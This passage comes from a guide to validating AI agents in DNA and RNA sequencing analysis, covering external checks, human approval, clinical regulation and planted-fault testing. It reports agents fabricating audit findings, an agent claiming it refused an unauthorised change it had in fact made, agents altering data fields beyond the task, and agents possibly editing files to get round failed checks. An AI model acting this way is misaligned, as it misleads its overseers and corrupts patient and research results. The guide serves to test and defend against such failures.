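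Several of the rules are worth copying. The variant-calling agent must cite a measurement for every decision. If it lacks the information to justify a threshold, it must report that and pass the decision to a person instead of using the default. It must also record each filter it applies, the reason for it, and the number of variants removed. A separate monitoring agent compares the steps with each other. In one example, three samples pass every individual check but have far more variants than expected given their normal alignment, which suggests contamination.

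The system still gives agents more control than an external check should. Agents decide whether each sample passes quality control and choose the filtering thresholds. In one example output, the agent lowers the laboratory's minimum from 10 reads per variant to 8. A person must approve the filtered variants before they go further, so the protection depends on that person noticing the change.

BaseCamp has no usable evaluation yet. The paper reports that the agent's settings led to 99.1% agreement with experts' variant calls, and it gives detection rates for several kinds of fault. But the captions label these values as placeholders, and one figure is "pending measurement", even though the abstract and conclusion present the results as findings. BaseCamp is a design with some good ideas, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that the split reduces errors.

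### A second model as reviewer

Another common safeguard is to have a second model review the first one's work. Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested a model as an auditor by planting errors in academic papers. Each paper received a typing error, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" in place of "robust") and an absurd phrase. They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 papers:

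| Papers per request | Errors planted | Errors found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| 8 | 144 | 4 | 2.8% | 1–7% |

When given eight papers per request, the model returned a tidy table of errors that didn't exist, including page numbers and made-up phrases such as "telepathic squirrel". The output gave no indication that the model had failed.

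Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the batch but are cautious about the mechanism. The model received links and had to fetch the papers itself, so it may never have opened most of them. A fetching problem looks likely because the increase from seven papers to eight is too small to explain such a drop by itself. The researchers tested the free version of one model and scored a single run of each kind.

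The test used documents, not sequencing reads, so the 50% and 2.8% figures don't estimate how often a model would find damaged FASTQ files. It is more relevant to a model that reviews an agent's report or log. The text should go directly into that model's request, in small batches, and every finding should be verified. A script can check that the quoted text appears in the document, which would have ruled out the finding about the telepathic squirrel. For sequencing, a script can rerun the command behind each finding.

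A second model also adds less protection than it seems to, because both models may overlook the same flaws. Suppose each misses 30% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 9% of flaws get past both. If instead neither model can detect 20% of the flaws, and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, each still misses 30% overall, but about 21% get past both. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* concludes that agreement between agents isn't independent evidence when they share a model family, training data or sources.

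A reviewer is still useful for questions that a script can't easily answer. For example, it can compare the methods described in a report with the code that ran. Auslander recommends this comparison for manuscripts, once people have finished their own review. The reviewer shouldn't be able to overrule a failed external check.

### Which failures need a person

Software can handle a failed download, but it can't decide whether a study still makes sense without one of its patients. This is a reasonable division of work:

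| Failure | Who resolves it |
|---|---|
| Checksum doesn't match | Software downloads the file again |
| Too many Ns, and a true copy exists | The agent fetches the copy and the checks run again |
| Too many Ns, and there is no copy | A person decides whether to drop the sample |
| Sex or genotype mismatch | A person investigates before any result leaves the batch |
| The limit looks wrong for this assay | The person responsible for the limit |
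| Proposed change to the genome build, groups or statistical model | A person, before the change |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* would also require human approval for anything that alters the clinical meaning of a result or releases sensitive data. It recommends specifying in advance a named reviewer for each approval, the evidence they will see and the conditions for going ahead. Without those details, human oversight can amount to someone approving the output at the end without examining it.

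The review is less strict than a rule to stop, because a failed check can limit the conclusion instead of ending the work. For instance, if disease status and sequencing batch coincide completely, no statistical method can separate their effects, but the agent could still describe the samples. This is sensible for weaknesses in study design but would be risky for ruined reads, because even a descriptive table of them can mislead.

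Auslander is stricter about statistics and says the researcher should choose the test before seeing the data, because a model makes it easy to try alternatives until one gives a significant result. Auslander would also forbid requests such as "can you remove outliers to make the trend clearer". An agent may produce the same result unasked if it drops samples after seeing the outcome, which is another reason to have a person approve exclusions.

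### What the report must show

A reader needs to know which samples are missing from the result and why. The first page of a report on 12 samples could look like this:

```
Samples received         12
Samples analysed         10
Samples excluded          2
   S07   10.0% Ns, limit 0.3%, no other copy
   S11   labelled male, high XIST, no Y-gene activity;
         the 10 analysed samples match their donors' genotypes
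         excluded by: (name, date)
Failed checks             3   S03 checksum, S07 Ns, S11 sex
Inputs replaced           1   S03, new download, checksum matches
Inputs edited             0
Limits changed            0
Steps repeated            2   settings unchanged
```

The numbers on this page have to add up, so that a reader can spot a sample that is missing without explanation. The external checks should generate the page from their own records, so that the agent can't leave out a failure.

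The report should include repeated steps because a retry can change what a result means. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* distinguishes fixing a file path, which is a technical repair, from changing a filter or a reference genome, which is a scientific decision. If the report describes only the last successful run, readers can't know how many other versions the agent tried.

Some decisions also need a sentence of explanation. The review's example is a note that the agent chose GRCh38 because the sample's coordinates and the gene annotations used it, and rejected GRCh37 after checking. The explanation doesn't need to include the model's private reasoning. Trattner (2026) argues in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes keeping a short record during the work.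 *Responsible Use of Large Language Models in Microbial Genomics and Bioinformatics* similarly recommends reporting how people verified the output and whether they accepted, revised or rejected it.

### Keeping alerts few enough to read

Reviewers who get too many false alarms will start to approve everything, and the number of false alarms grows quickly with the number of checks. Suppose a laboratory runs five checks on each of 96 good samples. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the laboratory will get an average of 4.8 false alarms per batch. At a rate of 0.1%, the average would be about one every two batches.

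Limits based on past samples can't achieve a false-alarm rate of 0.1% until the laboratory has 999 good samples. With only 30, the rate is 1 in 31, or about 15 false alerts per batch. For a new assay, the laboratory should therefore block only samples that clearly can't support the analysis and record borderline ones without alerting anyone. It can tighten the limits as it collects more samples.

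Related failures should produce one alert. If a whole run has poor quality scores, the reviewer should get one message about the run rather than 96 about its samples. The alert should also include the failed measurement and its limit, so the reviewer can see right away what is wrong.

Repeating every check after every command would add more noise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* recommends repeating validation after a scientifically important change, such as a new dataset, reference or statistical model. Checksums are a reasonable exception because they take little compute and produce no alert when nothing has changed.

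The review also suggests measuring the human part of the system, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers disagree and how many errors they find. An approval step that takes a lot of time and finds nothing may need simplifying. But it takes a long trial to detect rare problems. If 0.4% of samples come from the wrong person, there is a 67% chance that a laboratory's first 100 samples will include none, so it would be a mistake to drop the identity check because those samples showed no errors.

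### Requirements for clinical sequencing

In the United States, laboratories that test samples for patient care must follow the regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), in Part 493 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Three of the requirements bear directly on agents:

- The laboratory must have written procedures that keep each specimen positively identified from collection or receipt until it reports the result.
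- Control samples must meet the laboratory's criteria before it reports patients' results.
- A laboratory that develops its own test, or modifies an approved one, must first establish the test's performance, including its accuracy, precision, sensitivity and specificity.

CLIA doesn't set a national limit for Ns, mapping rate or coverage, so each laboratory has to justify its own. It also doesn't prescribe a particular genetic identity test. Genotyping every DNA sample on arrival, as Hu and colleagues' laboratories do, is one way to support the identification requirement. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories against more detailed checklists, and ISO 15189 is the international standard for medical laboratories.

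These rules are hard to follow with an agent that chooses a new pipeline for each patient, because the laboratory would have to show that every combination of tools works. Corpas and colleagues argue that a certified laboratory must be able to lock the software versions, validate the chosen configuration and keep an audit trail. They also want a replay mode that repeats an agent's logged decisions exactly, even though the model might produce different ones if run again.

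They propose three levels of validation. Exploratory research needs tests with empty and malformed files, and a researcher who reviews all outputs. Publishable analyses also need measured performance on public reference data. Patient care further requires regulatory review and validation at several independent sites. When they applied these levels to four published systems (CellAtria, AutoBA, Bio-Copilot and ClawBio), all four were still at the research level, and none had the published multi-site evidence needed for clinical use.

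A clinical laboratory can still use an agent alongside a locked pipeline, for example to investigate why a sample failed or to draft a request for a new sample. The pipeline and its limits then stay the same for every patient, and a qualified person decides what goes into the report.

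## Testing an agent with planted faults before relying on it

A laboratory can test how its own agent handles flawed data by planting known flaws in data it already understands and giving that data to the agent as ordinary work. It can't predict this from published benchmarks, because the agent's behavior depends on the model, the harness, the prompt and the data.

A first test takes only minutes. Tang suggests feeding AI-written code an empty file, misspelled gene names and text where numbers belong. If an agent turns any of these into a tidy table, it isn't ready for a longer test.

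### A known answer and graded faults

The full test starts with sound data and an established result. For human DNA, the Genome in a Bottle consortium publishes samples with lists of correct variants. Even a good pipeline doesn't match these lists completely. *Kuura*, which describes an automated DNA pipeline, reports that HaplotypeCaller found 95.8% of the known single-base variants in one sample and DeepVariant found 99.0%. The laboratory should therefore run its own fixed pipeline on the clean data first, then compare the agent's results with the pipeline's as well as with the published list.

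For RNA, a finished drug study can work. Suppose a study has six treated and six untreated blood samples, from men and women, and one gene is known to respond to the drug. Someone could plant these faults, each in a separate copy of the data:

| Planted fault | Effect | Evidence in the data | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of bases masked in one sample | 73% of 31-mers survive | Share of Ns | Report it, and continue only if the laboratory's limit allows |
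| 10% masked | 4% survive | Share of Ns, low mapping rate | Find a true copy or drop the sample |
| 50% masked | Practically none survive | Any record | The same |
| 90% masked | Practically none survive | Any record | The same |
| One treated man's file swapped with an untreated woman's | 67% of the true difference remains | Sex genes | Stop and ask a person |
| Three such swaps | None remains | Sex genes | The same |
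| Treatment column reversed | Every difference changes sign | The gene with the known response | The same |

A reversed treatment column does more harm than 90% masking and is much harder to notice, so testing an agent only on heavy masking would make it seem more reliable than it is.

Whoever builds the test should write down the right response to each fault before the first run. Running the fixed pipeline on each faulty copy helps by showing how much the fault changes the answer. They should also confirm that the files contain the evidence needed to detect the fault. For example, an agent shouldn't be marked as failing for missing a swap between two men's samples if it has no earlier genotypes to compare them with. In some runs, they can leave an intact copy of the damaged file on a server the agent can reach, to see whether the agent looks for one.

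Each faulty dataset also needs a matched clean control. The same script should produce both, with the masking rate set to zero for the control. Otherwise the faulty file might have a newer date or a different compression format, and the agent could tell the two apart without examining the reads. Without controls, an agent that rejects everything would get a perfect detection score, and the agents in DISCERN did reject most of the clean datasets. A few controls should look odd but be sound, such as a file in the SRA Lite format.

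### Running the test under working conditions

The agent should get the same prompt, tools and permissions as in real work, because a prompt that asks it to check the data would only measure how well it inspects data on request. *InquiTree* (2026) tested agents in a simulated research project that sometimes returned fake results. The models did about as well as chance when they were shown the fake results out of context and asked directly whether they were valid. Agents working within the project sometimes caught even fewer.

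Each run needs a new session and a fresh copy of the files, so that the agent can't read notes from an earlier run. The test also needs repeating, because agents are much less consistent than a fixed pipeline can be. *A Bioinformatics Whole-Genome Sequencing Workflow for Clinical Mycobacterium tuberculosis Complex Isolate Analysis* reports that its pipeline produced identical processed reads and variant files every time, apart from header information.

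Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT databases, with 2,128 runs in total. Every model made a harmful change on at least one task, but no model did so in every run of any task. In the main set of results, if a model sometimes caused harm on a task, a single run of that task had an 80% chance of looking safe. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce mixed results, so that figure may not apply elsewhere, but relying on one run is still risky. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unauthorised change in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, a tester needs 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

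The laboratory should do every run both with and without its external checks. Runs without the checks measure the agent's own judgement. With the checks on, the laboratory can measure how many bad results would still reach a reader, and see whether the agent tries to get round a failed check by editing a file or starting the aligner itself.

Someone who hasn't seen the checks should design some of the faults. Otherwise, this comparison can easily make the checks look better than they are. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught all 32 planted failures with one model and all 21 with another, but the researchers note that this result was guaranteed because they had created the failures by withholding exactly the tools that the detector's rules looked for. Likewise, a file with 10% Ns will always fail a check for more than 0.3% Ns.

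Testing the seven faults above and seven clean controls five times in each of the two conditions takes 140 runs. At two hours each, that is 280 machine-hours, though many runs can go in parallel.

### Five separate scores

| Score | When the agent earns it |
|---|---|
| Noticed | It mentions the flaw before delivering a result |
| Diagnosed | It names the right file and the right cause |
| Acted rightly | Its commands and files match the response written in advance |
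| Said so in the report | The final report describes the flaw and what the agent did about it |
| Accepted the clean data | It finishes without inventing a defect, dropping a sample or editing the data |

The first four scores apply to faulty data and the last to clean controls.

An agent can correctly reject a file but cite a defect other than the planted one, so its diagnosis needs its own score. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) scores the verdict and the detection of the fault separately for this reason. If an agent rejects a heavily masked file because of "leftover adapters", it is right to stop, but someone will waste time trimming the reads again.

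The score for what the agent did should come from the files, because the agent's account can be wrong. In 12 of 16 runs of one task in Khurdi's tests, Llama 3.3 70B made a change that required a board's approval, yet its output stated that it had refused. For sequencing, a script can compare the checksums of all input files before and after the run and list which samples the final analysis used.

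The scoring script should check the whole working directory. Khurdi ran the same task on three models kept for a final test, and 20 of the runs were harmful. The task's original scoring program passed 18 of those because it checked only the fields that the task was about, and the agents had changed others.

Here is an invented example of how a completion score can hide the difference between two agents. Each agent does 40 runs on faulty data and 40 on clean data. Every faulty dataset has one damaged sample that the agent could drop and still finish the analysis.

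| Invented results | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| **Completed the analysis** | **76 of 80 (95%)** | **76 of 80 (95%)** |
| Noticed the fault | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Diagnosed it | 31 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Acted rightly | 8 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Said so in the report | 5 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Accepted the clean data | 38 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

Agent B is the better choice. Agent A detects slightly more faults, but it usually leaves the damaged sample in the analysis without telling the reader. If some of the faults had required the agent to stop, Agent A would have had the higher completion score.

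### How many trials are enough

Suppose an agent misses a fault with probability p in each trial. The chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a miss | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
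|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Ten trials without a miss are consistent with an agent that misses a quarter of faults. Supporting a miss rate under 5% takes at least 59 trials if the agent misses none, 93 if it misses one, and 124 if it misses two. The laboratory should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the result looks good invalidates the bound. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so supporting a false-alarm rate under 5% takes at least 59 clean datasets without one.

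All of this assumes independent trials, and repeats of one fault aren't independent evidence about other faults. If an agent always caught masked reads but never caught a reversed treatment column, sixty runs on masked reads would still give an upper bound of 4.9% on its miss rate.

Six faults with ten repeats each also make 60 runs, but they test only six faults. If the agent catches all six every time, the same formula with n = 6 gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of other kinds of fault it would miss. This bound assumes that the six are a random sample of the faults that could occur, which is rarely true.

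Repeats are still necessary, because they show how often the agent fails on a particular fault. But after a few repeats, the laboratory usually learns more from a new fault in a different dataset than from another run of an old one. The seven faults in the drug study are a reasonable start, but they can't support a claim that the agent misses fewer than 5% of faults in general. That would take about 60 different cases, with varied causes, severities and source data.

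### Obvious faults and answers the agent already knows

The masked reads in BioAgent Bench were much easier to spot than most real damage. A laboratory's own rejected samples provide more realistic faults. In the tuberculosis study, 77 of 315 samples (24%) failed quality control. Samples like these have messy combinations of problems that a script rarely reproduces, although their true answers may be harder to establish.

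Public data poses a different problem because the agent may know the answer or be able to download it. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to measure how much this matters, replacing the names of genes and diseases with meaningless codes.

| Task | What the prompt supplies | Correct with names | Correct with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about DNA or protein sequences | The sequences | 95% | 100% |
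| Pick the gene behind a genetic association | A name and a list of candidates | 74% | 8% |

With the names hidden, the model did about as well on the gene task as guessing would (about 9%), so it had been relying on the names. On the sequence task, hiding the names made no clear difference.

In a third task, the model had to predict whether a drug programme would advance in clinical trials. It was right 78% of the time with the names and the evidence, 53% with the evidence alone and 84% with the names alone. Brilli and Georgila found signs that the model was recalling recorded outcomes, though they warn that removing the names also removes useful context.

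Renaming the files doesn't disguise a well-known genome, because the reads still identify it. Unpublished samples are safer. If the laboratory has to use public data, it can insert a few hundred variants into the reads. An agent that copies the published list will miss them. The laboratory can also ask the model the same question without supplying data, and if the answer is right, the test may be measuring memory. Cutting off internet access prevents downloads, but if the agent has access in real work, it is better to leave access on and log every download.

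### Graders that can't see what happened

BioAgent Bench's main grader had no access to the agent's commands. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested how well graders work with limited information in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. They built 637 pairs of runs from simulated personal-assistant tasks, with one faulty run and one clean control in each pair, and graded them in several ways with the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

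| Grader | What it could see | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's final answer | 51% | 68% |
| Gandalf | The answer and final files | 52% | 43% |
| Autorubric | The answer and the full log | 84% | 13% |
| Gandalf | The answer, final files and full log | 74% | 7% |
| Sauron | The same, through targeted searches | 97% | 2% |

A useful summary is the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of clean runs flagged. Gandalf scores 9 points without the log and 67 with it. Sauron scores 95, but Sanayei and colleagues developed it themselves, and they didn't test it on sequencing.

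Even with the full log, Gandalf and Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones when the fault was a contradiction between the agent's claims and the final files. A report that says the agent excluded sample 7 when it didn't has this kind of fault.

A fixed program is a better grader than a language model wherever the files clearly show whether the agent responded correctly. In *From Prose to Properties*, a fixed checker found all 553 planted faults in a set of recorded evidence, while two language-model graders given the same evidence found 342 and 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls. A model can then grade the diagnosis and the wording of the report, and a person can review a sample of its grades.

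Automatic scoring can also fail for trivial reasons. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that in 25 of 840 chemistry runs, Llama left out the line the scoring program expected, though in 17 of them it had written the correct value elsewhere. The same study warns against counting a run as an ordinary failure if a step limit or server fault cut it short. A laboratory should count such runs separately, because a server crash during alignment doesn't show that the agent rejected the data.

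### Errors in the test itself

The reference answer can be wrong or depend on choices missing from the instructions. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited two scientific benchmarks with a tool called BenchGuard. The tool prompts a language model to find contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software setup.

Specialists had reviewed ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 tasks, several times, but a later check still found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. For example, one task told the agent to analyse a certain file, but the reference solution used a different one.

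They also audited 50 bioinformatics tasks from BixBench and found reference solutions with undocumented steps:

- A task asked for the correlation between gene length and average activity in protein-coding genes. The reference solution first filtered the genes by activity, which the instructions didn't mention.
- A task asked for a comparison between patients with a mutation in the gene *ASXL1* and controls. The reference solution also adjusted for sex.
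- A task asked for all genes with significantly different activity. The reference solution silently dropped two samples.

An agent that follows such instructions exactly can get a different number and fail. The last example is especially awkward in a test of data handling, because the answer key omits samples without notice. All five models in the audit caught the omission, but the experts who had reviewed the 50 tasks did not.

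Those experts had revised 17 of the tasks, fixing 24 problems. Together, the five models identified 20 of the 24, and the best single model identified 13. Most of the problems were missing details in the instructions. The audit cost $14.38, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates and minor warnings, so people still had to sort through them. Tu and colleagues report that reviewing all the findings that matched no expert correction took less than an hour. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) extends automated auditing to 168 benchmarks.

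A laboratory can run similar checks on a small scale. A colleague who hasn't seen the answer key should analyse the clean data with only the agent's prompt as instructions. If the result differs from the answer key, the prompt may be missing a filter or a covariate. A model can then compare the prompt, answer key and scoring script, and a person can review its output. Someone should also measure each planted fault after creating it, since a script meant to mask 10% of bases may have masked 1% or none.

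### When to retest

*Integration of next-generation sequencing in clinical diagnostic molecular pathology laboratories*, an expert opinion on tumour sequencing, recommends validating each assay for the sample type and conditions in which the laboratory will use it. Working outside those conditions raises the risk of false positives and false negatives. The same reasoning applies to agents, and any of these changes is a reason to repeat the test:

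| Change | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| New model | It may notice more faults but repair them unsafely, or reject more sound data |
| New harness | The agent may have different tools, permissions or retry rules |
| New prompt | A line such as "always produce a results file" may discourage stopping |
| New assay | The old faults and limits may not suit the new data |

Some providers update a model without changing its name, so the laboratory should request a fixed version where possible and record it with each run.

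A small retest can miss a serious decline. If an agent used to notice 95% of faults and now notices 80%, a tester needs about 75 independent trials before the change and 75 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few quick trials each week can still reveal a complete breakdown, such as an agent that no longer opens the metadata.

Planted faults also become less useful once the laboratory has adjusted the agent to catch them. If the laboratory rewrites the prompt because the agent missed a reversed treatment column, catching that same fault next time is weak evidence that the agent has improved in general. The laboratory should keep some faults unused for the retest and add new ones from real incidents.

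For patient care, a laboratory also needs to send some physical samples with known answers through the entire process, because editing a FASTQ file can't show whether staff would notice two swapped tubes. *When tests don’t fit the rules*, which discusses sequencing tests for infections, argues that simulated data can support validation but that laboratories must ultimately validate the bench work and the software together.
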